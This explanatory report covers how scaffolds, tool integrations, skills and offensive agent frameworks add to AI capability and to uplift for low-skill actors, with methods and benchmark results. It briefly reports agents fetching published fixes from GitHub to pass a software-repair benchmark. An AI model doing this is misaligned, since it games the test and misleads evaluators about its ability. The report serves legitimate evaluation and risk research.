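# How much scaffolds, plugins and ready-made agent components add to what low-skill actors can do with AI

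## What are agent components, and what does uplift for a low-skill actor mean?

An AI agent is a language model running inside other software. That software calls the model repeatedly, connects it to programs such as a web browser or a terminal, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Much of this software is free, and a person who could not have written any of it can download it, connect a model and use it, usually for ordinary tasks such as repairing code or sorting email.

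Attackers also download ready-made agent software. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, an alert of 1 December 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The intruders had used what CISA calls agentic offensive frameworks (AOFs), packages in which language-model agents automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA named five, including ARTEX and Cairn. Such cases have given governments and companies a practical reason to ask how much of an agent's capability comes from the model and how much from the software around it, since they can restrict one without restricting the other.

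### The layers of an agent

The innermost layer is the base model, the trained language model as its developer ships it, without outside software. It takes in and produces only text. Given a faulty program, it can write a corrected line, but it cannot open the file, save the change or check that the program now runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates this gap between text and action with a flight booking. An agent's last message may be "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

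The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model. Its core is a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. For example, the owner of a calendar program that shows 29 February in the wrong years might ask an agent to fix it. The scaffold combines the owner's complaint with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text to the model. The model outputs a request to read the file that computes dates. The scaffold reads the file, appends its contents to the earlier text and calls the model again. The next output might request an edit, and the one after that a run of the program's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold sends the error message to the model, and the next output can request a different repair. The loop stops when the output contains only a message to the owner.

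The model proposes steps but never touches the file itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes the scaffold as determining what the model sees, what it can do and how errors are detected.

The loop itself can be tiny. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents for *Harness Engineering*, and the smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines and a single tool. Its reported scores on a standard test of bug-fixing are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose, because the developers measured their own systems, with different models and at different dates, but it suggests that the bare loop is not hard to come by. According to the paper, most of the extra code in the large products is for safety controls, recovery from failures, cost management and ways for users to extend them.

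Tool integrations, or plugins, form the next layer, and each connects the model to one outside program or service. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts them by what they do: perception tools read data (for example, by searching for tickets), reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by sending an email or editing a file. Some tools serve one narrow purpose, but others, such as control of a mouse or a web browser, let an agent do nearly everything a person could do at the same computer. In Stein's analysis, tools determine which actions an agent can take, while its ability to stay on track through a long, complicated task depends on the model and on memory.

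Memory is a separate layer because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and every round of the loop adds more text. Codex replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version once it passes a set length, and some scaffolds also store notes for later sessions. Without such measures, the calendar repair would still work, but a job of several hundred steps would run out of room.

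Finally, a scaffold may run several agents together, for example with one drafting a solution while another criticises it. BlueDot, which runs an introductory course on AI, lists this among the common types of scaffolding. Using several agents is optional. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, argues that a harness needs four things and nothing more: a loop, tools, management of the context, and at least one control, such as a spending limit or an automatic check, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. The list doesn't include a particular model, and the same scaffold can run with different ones, so a free package published in spring may do more by autumn because a better model has come out.

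A component is any part of an agent other than the model: the scaffold, a tool integration, a file of instructions, or a whole agent framework. Programmers often use "framework" to mean a library for building their own agents, and Barbaste and colleagues found no general-purpose library of that kind in any of their eleven systems. CISA's frameworks are closer to finished products. They bundle a scaffold with tool integrations, and often with several cooperating agents, and the user supplies the model. This second kind of framework is the one that could matter to someone who cannot program.

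### How components reach their users

Most components are shared as open-source code, which anyone may copy and alter. By late 2025, more than 1.1 million public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing such code, imported a toolkit for working with language models, up 178 per cent in a year, according to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*.

Since late 2024, tool integrations have had a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To make a calendar service available to agents, for example, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol can then use the service. Anthropic handed the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By then, according to the project's own count (Model Context Protocol, 2025), its development kits had over 97 million downloads a month and there were 10,000 active servers. Stein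 collected 177,436 public MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, two thirds of them for software development. Over those months, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of total use, though Stein inferred use from downloads and could not see whether agents called the tools.

A newer kind of component, the agent skill, contains hardly any code. It is a set of written instructions, usually a single text file, on which tools an agent should use and in what order. Registries list skills much as an app store lists apps. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tracked ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw, and found 33,399 listings in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in July. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that SkillsMP, a broader index of public skill files from GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills on 6 June. These figures measure supply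 rather than use. On ClawHub, the top tenth of skills drew 47 per cent of all downloads, and 78 per cent of listings had no stars or comments from users.

Skills matter for low-skill users because they can supply the know-how of someone who has done a task before, and the user doesn't have to read or understand it. Tool integrations give an agent the means to do the task, but the two are now merging. *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* (Smith, 2026) reported in November that MCP servers can deliver instructions along with the tools.

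Commercial coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, come with the layers already assembled, so the user installs one product. They also accept outside add-ons. Nine of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined accept skill files in the same format, and eight accept MCP tools, so a component written for one agent will often work in others.

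### Code, weights and access

"Releasing an AI system" can mean three different things. The first is releasing a scaffold's code without a model, as OpenAI does with Codex CLI. The program sends each request over a network to a model service, and the user can choose any service that accepts the program's request format.

Releasing weights means publishing the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer that offers access through an interface keeps the model on its own machines, where it can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts.

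The three can be combined freely. When someone runs a free framework on a hosted model, the company hosting the model can still see what passes through and cut it off. No one can do that when the same framework runs on downloaded weights. Copies of published code, like copies of published weights, persist after the author takes the original down.

### What uplift means

Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with a given aid and what the same actor would achieve without it. If a person succeeds by following an agent's directions, the success shows uplift only to the extent that the person would have failed, or done worse, with a search engine, a textbook and software already in circulation. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal gain over conventional tools and calls for experiments with at least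 three arms: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone arm matters for agents because, if the agent does as well without a person, the person has contributed little beyond the goal.

Their measure is a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone),

so that U = 1 means no gain. Ratios and differences can rank the same results in opposite orders. Suppose 5 novices in 100 complete a task unaided and 20 complete it with help: U is 4, and 15 more people in every hundred succeed. If help raises the number from 50 to 90, U is only 1.8, but 40 more succeed. Where nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. In practice one would want to know how many people tried, since ten failures out of ten are compatible with a success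 rate of several per cent.

Researchers and companies use "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting definitions. A RAND paper counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute used the term to mean the help that bad actors get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no humans.

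Even within the safety sense, "the aid made a difference" can describe four different changes.

- **The task becomes possible.** A person who would have failed however often they tried now succeeds at least once.
- **It becomes more reliable.** The person could already succeed sometimes and now does so more often.
- **It becomes cheaper.** The result is the same, for less money or fewer hours of work.
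- **It becomes repeatable at scale.** One person can do many times over what previously took a separate effort each time.

An agent that can often do a task may still be far from reliable. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of attempts. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 per cent, while the chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is above 98 per cent. Which figure matters depends on how much harm a failure does. An airline's booking agent has to work every time, but a burglar trying door handles needs only one unlocked door. A scaffold that merely retries adds a lot to tasks like the burglar's, where one success is enough.

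CISA describes the offensive frameworks as adding scale. The agency says they let attackers hit more organisations, faster and by more routes, without changing the attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. That is uplift, and it may be the worse kind for defenders, but it is not evidence that people who could do nothing before can now break into a network.

### Who counts as a low-skill actor

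A low-skill actor is a person who could neither carry out the harmful task alone nor build the software needed for it. Since the late 1980s, people in computer security have derisively used the term "script kiddie", or "skid", for someone who runs attack programs that others wrote without much idea of how they work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the skids of the 1990s as learners who borrowed tools. A market in tools developed, followed by a market in help with using them, and from the 2000s sellers combined the two and rented them out as a service. Most cybercrime now relies on pre-made parts.

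Any claim about what AI adds has to start from this history, because an unskilled attacker without an agent framework can usually use a script or rented service that already works. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that low-skill actors got little from AI coding tools compared with pre-made scripts, and that the main beneficiaries were people who already had skills. Their paper dates from March 2026, before the incidents that CISA describes, and deals mostly with chatbots and coding assistants rather than ready-made offensive frameworks. Those frameworks are themselves pre-made, which is the kind of help low-skill actors have always preferred.

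Skill also needs to be distinguished from other things an amateur may or may not have. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes each actor as on a ladder with some rungs already in place. The rungs include expertise, money, infrastructure, materials and personnel. AI can supply only some of the missing ones. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not provide centrifuges. A rich novice can hire experts, and a patient one can acquire some of the expertise, so a study that gives its volunteers an afternoon and no budget measures the effects of limited time and money as well as limited skill. Intent is another separate factor, because volunteers in a trial have no intent to cause harm, while a determined attacker may persist long after a volunteer would have stopped.

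Published definitions of low skill differ. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026), a study of automated data collection from websites, assumes a user who can run Python scripts and operate consumer agent software but lacks deeper expertise. It also assumes limited time, budget and computing power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a "low-skill, lone actor with limited resources" who wants to cause a public disturbance, and suggests counting success as completing a laboratory protocol with poor reagents and no new equipment. The first user would have more technical skill than anyone else in many offices, so a result about one of these actors is weak evidence about the other.

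### The model or the framework

Suppose someone who meets the definition downloads a free framework, connects a model and succeeds at something that was beyond them. That success doesn't show which part made the difference. The same model might have been enough in an ordinary chat window, with the person copying commands back and forth by hand. Or the framework might have been enough with a much weaker model, because its tools and written instructions already contained the expertise. The task may have required both, or an old script with no AI in it might have worked as well. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) allows for gains from better models or from better memory, feedback and working environments. A test of the finished agent cannot separate these gains because, as Anthropic notes, it measures the scaffold and the model together.

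Uplift is usually defined by comparing a person with AI to a person without it, which doesn't show how much a particular component adds. Measuring that requires comparing the same person using the same model with and without the component, and the methods for doing so are still at an early stage. Policy has mostly focused on models rather than components. Many proposals sort models by the amount of computing used to train them, but BlueDot points out that this figure becomes a poorer guide to capability when users can add scaffolding after release.

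## How can the share of a capability that comes from components be measured?

Measuring what a scaffold contributes takes at least four scores, from two models that each attempt the same tasks with and without it. This is a small factorial design, the usual way to study more than one cause, in which the experimenter runs every combination of the chosen models and scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends a two-by-two grid as the minimum, with the same task order, computing environment, scoring program and stopping rules throughout. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics problems, adds the provider to the conditions to hold constant, because two companies that serve the same model may add different instructions or handle long inputs differently.

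Scaffolds may need to be tested on more than one set of tasks. According to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), if each scaffold is run on only one benchmark, the results cannot show whether it is good in general or happens to suit that benchmark.

Once the grid is full, every score splits into parts. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests agents on medical tasks, uses the standard split:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + chance variation.

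The model effect is a model's average score across all scaffolds minus the overall average. The scaffold effect is a scaffold's average score across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is how far a particular model-scaffold pair scores above or below what those two effects predict. Chance variation is the difference in results when the same pair repeats the same tasks, and only repeated runs can measure it.

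### A worked example

The success rates in this table are invented.

| | No scaffold | With scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Strong model | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Gain from the stronger model | 25 points | 55 points | |

The scaffold adds 10 points to the weak model and 40 to the strong one. The interaction is the difference between those gains, 30 points. Switching from the weak model to the strong one gives the same figure, because it adds 25 points without the scaffold and 55 with it.

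Suppose an amateur had only the weak model last year and has both the strong model and the scaffold this year, a rise from 5 to 70 per cent. The scaffold's share of that 65-point rise depends on which came first. If the scaffold came first, it added 10 points and the better model added 55, so the scaffold's share is 15 per cent. If the better model came first, it added 25 points and the scaffold added 40, so the scaffold's share is 62 per cent.

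Averaging the two orders gives the scaffold 25 points and the model 40. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain. In the example, it splits the interaction equally, with 15 points going to each side. Financial analysts face the same problem when several inputs to a forecast change at once, and *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends the Shapley value because it doesn't depend on the order of the changes. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but the four scores don't require it. *MedicalHarness* instead credits the whole interaction to the harness when it computes a "harness share" of the variation in scores. By that formula, the invented scaffold's share is 35 per cent, or 26 per cent if the interaction isn't credited to it.

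Policymakers usually need a different number, which is how much the gain would shrink if one part were unavailable. Withholding the scaffold would prevent 40 points of the gain if the strong model were already public, and withholding the strong model would prevent 55 if the scaffold were already public. These figures add up to 95 points, more than the entire gain of 65, because both count the part of the gain that requires the model and the scaffold together. They therefore can't be treated as shares of the gain, but decisions about release depend on them.

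Ratios and differences can give different answers about which model a scaffold helps more, as they can for uplift. The scaffold triples the weak model's success rate but multiplies the strong model's by only 2.3.

The measured share also depends on which models and scaffolds are tested. Zhang and colleagues ran three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. Splitting the variation among their nine published averages attributes about 88 per cent to the scaffold, 3 per cent to the model and 9 per cent to the interaction between them. But the team had chosen models that stood close together on a public ranking, which made a small model effect almost certain, and scaffolds that ranged from a deliberately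 minimal design to one with extensive checking and recovery. Testing one weak and one strong model could reverse the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable strength.

The same method can measure the contribution of each part of a scaffold. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. With a small open-weight model, on questions that require facts from several articles and are scored from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177. Planning had a value of −0.029, so on average it lowered the score. Liu puts tool use at 70 per cent of the scaffold's value, but this percentage counts losses as if they were gains of the same size. The five values sum to 0.164, so by ordinary addition tool use contributed more than the entire net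 improvement. On school mathematics problems, reflection mattered far more than it had on the factual questions. Experiments of this kind quickly become large, because each further component doubles the number of combinations to test.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a programming test aren't the same amount of improvement. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, translated gains into compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor k for which

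score of the plain model at compute kC = score of the enhanced model at compute C.

Suppose that training a model with ten times the compute raises its score on a benchmark by 10 points, and that adding a scaffold raises it by 7. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the scaffold improves the score as much as training the model with 10^(7/10), or about five, times the compute.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark. If tenfold compute adds only 1 point, the same 7-point scaffold has a k of ten million (10^7), but only because extra training helps so little on that test. Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark. The straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they describe some of the estimates in that group as implausibly high.

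Their review ran no new experiments. It drew on published results for what the paper calls post-training enhancements, of five types:

- tools, such as a calculator or a web browser
- prompting, such as asking for reasoning step by step
- scaffolding, including programs that turn a model into an agent
- solution choice, in which a system generates many answers and selects one
- data, meaning better examples for fine-tuning

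Most of the enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Many of these estimates are lower bounds, because the method often involved finding a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, so the range of 5 to 20 that people sometimes quote may understate the gains. Gains also varied by task. Toolformer, a model that Meta researchers fine-tuned to use several tools, gained the equivalent of more than 20 times the training compute on factual and mathematical questions but nothing on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, while the compute needed to run the model sometimes rose a hundredfold.

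These numbers measure the contribution of components less well than they seem to. Data enhancements change the model's weights, and so did several of the tool enhancements, so much of the gain comes from changes to the model itself. The paper's summary has only one figure for scaffolding, a gain above 10 for an agent design called LATS. Running on GPT-3.5, LATS beat a simply prompted GPT-4 on short programming problems, at an estimated 80 times the usual running cost. The authors gave no figure for most agents, because a plain model cannot browse a website or execute code however much compute goes into its training, so no value of k makes the two sides equal. They suggested comparing agent designs with each other instead.

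Later research has made a single multiplier harder to defend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, because some improvements are worth more in larger models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes one of the paper's comparisons, between the Transformer design behind today's language models and an older design. Using the Transformer was equivalent to having 6.3 times the compute in very small training runs and 26 times in runs thirty times larger. This comparison concerns model design, but the invented scaffold above would show the same pattern because it helps the strong model more.

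Epoch AI collected estimates of yearly progress in the initial phase of training that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, and notes that none fully captures improvements made afterwards. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes those later improvements and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic of threefold a year for post-training enhancements alone. That figure covers prompting and synthetic data as well as tools and scaffolds, so it doesn't isolate components either.

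### METR's case study and the safety margin

In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, directly measured the contributions of both the model and the components on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, server repairs and questions that required web searches. In a basic scaffold that could do little more than run commands, OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded in 5 per cent of tasks before the company had trained it to follow instructions. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 reached 30 per cent in the same scaffold, a gain of 26 points before rounding.

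METR then improved the scaffold by adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and a second trained model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose by 8 points to 38 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's 26 points count towards the model as shipped, and the 8 points are a rough estimate for components. The estimate is rough partly because the model that chose between actions was a fine-tuned GPT-4.

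Two ready-made open-source agents, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's far simpler basic loop with the same model. A novice who downloaded either agent would have done worse on these tasks than with the basic loop.

METR called its results inconclusive. It had kept some groups of tasks only after seeing a similar agent succeed at them, which may have exaggerated the differences. But the tasks were not especially dangerous, and OpenAI had probably optimised its model for ordinary work, so there might be more room for improvement in harmful domains. METR also never ran the raw model in the better scaffolds, so the study cannot show whether good components would have made up for missing post-training.

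METR's example evaluation protocol (2024) is meant to estimate how much stronger a model might become after its developer has tested it. The developer measures the model, adjusts the score upward for improvements that others could plausibly make, and compares the adjusted score with a danger threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision being made. For instance, it must allow for outsiders' fine-tuning if the weights are to become public. METR gave no general figure, saying that it did not yet have a mapping from scores to precautions that it felt able to defend.

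Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar buffer, with protective measures that start below the level of capability considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts and treated the threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company acknowledged the uncertainty about later enhancements but did not give the size of any buffer.

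This interaction makes any fixed margin unreliable. A developer that had measured the hypothetical scaffold on the weak model would have set a margin of 10 points, which would have been 30 points too small when the strong model came out.

### What distorts the measurements

**Unequal budgets.** A scaffold may do better only because it makes the model work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute kept one simple scaffold and raised its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Going from the typical budget to a much larger one added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a general-knowledge test. On the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget was already large, nearly doubling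 it added 0.3 points. If one scaffold can use ten times as many tokens as another, a comparison could therefore show a 12-point difference on some tests that comes only from the extra tokens.

Matching the budgets is not always the right remedy, because using more tokens can be part of how a scaffold works. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), agents that had to stop and report difficulties used more tokens than the plain version in every comparison on two sets of puzzles. On one of the sets, the scaffolds that used more tokens also had higher average scores. The extra tokens may have improved the scores, but an agent that gets further in a puzzle also has more left to do, and so uses more tokens. Reporting the score at several budgets avoids having to choose whether to match them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this, and add that scores at low budgets are informative about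 misuse by people with few resources.

Developers adjust a scaffold's prompts and tools to suit one model, and another model may then do badly with it for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Zhang and colleagues cite a scaffold by the company LangChain that scored lower with a model other than the one it had been tuned for. METR gave the same warning about its own study, because it had developed its techniques mostly on GPT-4 and then applied them to GPT-3.5. The weaker model might have done better with as much attention. Companies' own results have the same problem. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* attributes their typical lead of 2 to 4 points over open-source agents to their scaffolds.

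Components' share is also hard to measure when a model writes the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, gained more accuracy from scaffolds written by stronger models than from scaffolds it had written for itself. A factorial analysis would credit the whole gain to the scaffold, though some of it clearly came from the stronger model's abilities. This matters because low-skill actors might gain some of the abilities of a model they cannot use by downloading a free scaffold.

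Test answers can leak into a scaffold and inflate its measured effect. One of the standard agents for τ-bench, a test of customer-service work, comes with worked examples to imitate, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) relays a finding that some of these overlap with the test. The researchers who found the overlap dropped that scaffold from their analysis. Models can also have seen test questions in training, which inflates the model effect. An agent with a web browser may find the questions online, which would look like a benefit of the browsing tool.

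**Under-elicitation**, or putting too little effort into bringing out what a model can do, can bias a comparison in either direction. The comparison will overstate what components add if the plain model is badly prompted and understate it if the scaffold is badly built. In METR's protocol, the practical test of sufficient effort is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score.

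Software faults can cause errors as large as the effect being measured. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published a plan in advance, then tested five models with three scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants. A fault interrupted many runs of the two more elaborate scaffolds with Anthropic's models. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 points when the interrupted runs were counted as failures and 28 points when they were excluded. Contrary to the plan, the simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so even the 28-point gap combines the effects of scaffold structure and choice of tools.

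The right amount of elicitation depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights wants to know what a skilled team could achieve with months of work. Someone studying low-skill actors wants to know what the agent does with its default settings and an ordinary budget, which an expert's best result would overstate.

### A trial that isolates components

None of these grids includes a person. To find out what components add for novices, researchers would randomly assign volunteers to three groups and give every group the same harmless task, such as repairing the faulty calendar program described earlier.

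1. **No AI.** Participants have a search engine, manuals and existing software.
2. **Chat only.** They also have a model in a chat window, and must carry out its suggestions by hand.
3. **Ready-made agent.** They have the same model inside a free agent framework that can act on the computer.

The difference between the first two arms is the uplift from chatting with the model. The difference between the second and the third is what the components add for someone who already has that model. For example, if 10, 25 and 45 per cent of participants succeeded in the three arms, chat would have added 15 percentage points and the agent another 20. Two more arms, with chat and agent versions of a second model, would show whether the components' contribution depends on the model.

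Trials on harmless tasks have already used both halves of this design. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) assigned patients either to a chatbot with minimal instructions, meant to resemble ordinary use, or to one of two structured agents. Every patient had some form of AI, so the trial could compare wrappers but not measure uplift over having no AI. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) gave visitors to 100 shopping sites either no agent or one of two models in the same scaffold, which isolated the effect of the model. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with human staff instead.

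If the researchers install the agent in advance, they measure how much it helps a novice who already has it working. If participants install it themselves, the researchers must count those who give up as failures, because dropping them would leave only the more capable people in the third arm. The arms also need the same time limit and allowance for model use. Many chat products can now search the web or run code, so the researchers would have to switch those functions off in the second arm to keep it free of components.

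It is difficult to keep participants in the no-AI arm from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use commercial AI tools at home after a session. It also asks researchers to state how they defined a novice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, an earlier proposal for laboratory studies, expects most volunteers to be highly motivated college students with some knowledge of AI, who may get more out of an agent than the people of concern would.

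By the usual calculation, such a trial would need about 85 participants in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 25 per cent from one of 45 per cent, and about 325 in each arm to distinguish 25 per cent from 35 per cent. The laboratory proposal calls for direct observation of every participant and estimates that ethical review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months. By then a newer model may be available for the same free framework, and because model and framework interact, the old result could be a poor guide to what the new pair will do.

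## What do benchmarks show when models and scaffolds are varied?

Few published agent scores come from studies that test every model with every scaffold. When Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public comparison of agents, they found that anyone had tested four or more of its models with the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks. Several teams have since run many models in many scaffolds on ordinary work such as software repair. Such comparisons are much rarer for security tasks, so most of the evidence on how much scaffolds matter comes from harmless tasks.

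### Specialised and general scaffolds

The leaderboard's benchmarks cover programming, web browsing, scientific computing and airline customer service. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on them in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks, they ran the models both in a scaffold built for that kind of task and in a general-purpose agent.

In their own experiment with three similar models, Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the variation to the scaffold. The leaderboard figures they collected also show large differences between scaffolds in software repair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed for editing code, but 34 per cent in the general-purpose agent. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 per cent, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. The test has only 50 tasks, but a 34-point gap is 17 tasks, far more than chance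 would produce.

It is hard to tell how typical these drops are, because the leaderboard lacks results for many combinations of model and scaffold. For software repair, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analysed data on 24 models and two scaffolds, but only 26 of the 48 possible pairs had results. Nearly every model ran in just one of the two scaffolds.

The paper estimates how far a ranking would survive a change of tasks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete systems, each consisting of a model and its scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on the nine benchmarks. For models considered apart from their scaffolds, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. More tasks would barely help. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

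V_model ÷ (V_model + V_pair ÷ n),

where V_model is the variance among the models' underlying abilities, V_pair is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, a test with one scaffold can never do better than 0.5, while a test with four can reach 0.8. On the leaderboard, even an infinite supply of similar tasks would raise reliability by about 0.10 at most.

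How much the ranking of models changes between scaffolds also depends on the task. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce published computations, the rankings were similar across scaffolds, with an agreement of 0.85. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, agreement was 0.15, though this estimate is very uncertain.

### Many models in many scaffolds

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of ten models and seven harnesses on the same 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a set of business records, so its results have no missing combinations. Each combination had one attempt per task and at most 150 turns. A scoring program checked the finished files, gave partial credit for completed parts and gave no credit if the agent had broken a safety rule.

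For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5 to 9.5 points out of 100. The tenth, a small open-weight model called Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another. Yao and colleagues compared its runs and found that it sometimes chose the wrong tools, and sometimes recovered from an error but didn't finish the job. No harness was best for all ten models.

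About 51 per cent of the variation among the 70 average scores is attributable to the model, 11 per cent to the harness and 38 per cent to the interaction between them, which here includes chance. Including one badly matched model, Qwen3.8-27B, more than doubles the interaction's share. Without it, the shares are about 71, 11 and 17 per cent.

The gaps were larger on a separate set of 26 tasks that involved images or other media. Kimi-K3, for example, scored 28.1 in one harness and 72.7 in another. With so few tasks and one attempt at each, the exact scores are unreliable, but a 45-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

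In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested fewer harnesses on a wider range of tasks. They ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task, at a computing cost of more than $300,000. Each model ran both in Terminus-2, a fairly plain harness that works with any company's models, and in its own developer's product. After they adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 0.451 and the best and worst harnesses by 0.087, so the range among models was 5.2 times as large.

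That ratio partly reflects the choice of models, which ranged from OpenAI's very small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. But Shi and colleagues also examined 6,028 failed attempts by three leading models, and the most common failures in every harness were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests. Terminus-2 had a weakness of its own because it lacks a built-in step for checking and correcting work, and agents using it struggled when a task needed several rounds of revision.

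*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether an agent solved the task and whether it stopped normally with gradable output, which a score usually combines. The study tested each of four main models in each of four harnesses on six benchmarks, and collected 52,168 runs, including some with other systems. The harness in which a model most often finished cleanly was not always the one in which it solved the most tasks. The ranking of harnesses also varied by model and benchmark.

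### How much is chance?

An agent that repeats the same tasks will usually get a slightly different score each time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten identical runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, differed by up to 6 points. Most comparisons of harnesses run each pair of model and harness only once. Even if seven harnesses were equally good, their best and worst scores would differ, so some of the 5-to-9.5-point gaps in *Harness-Bench* must be noise.

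Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs unchanged as a control. All seven models attempted 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 others. The agents had no internet access. In early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of attempts, and Liu and Han discarded those results.

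On the hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as running the same harness again. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points, and every difference was compatible with zero. On the larger set, eight of twelve comparisons were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction.

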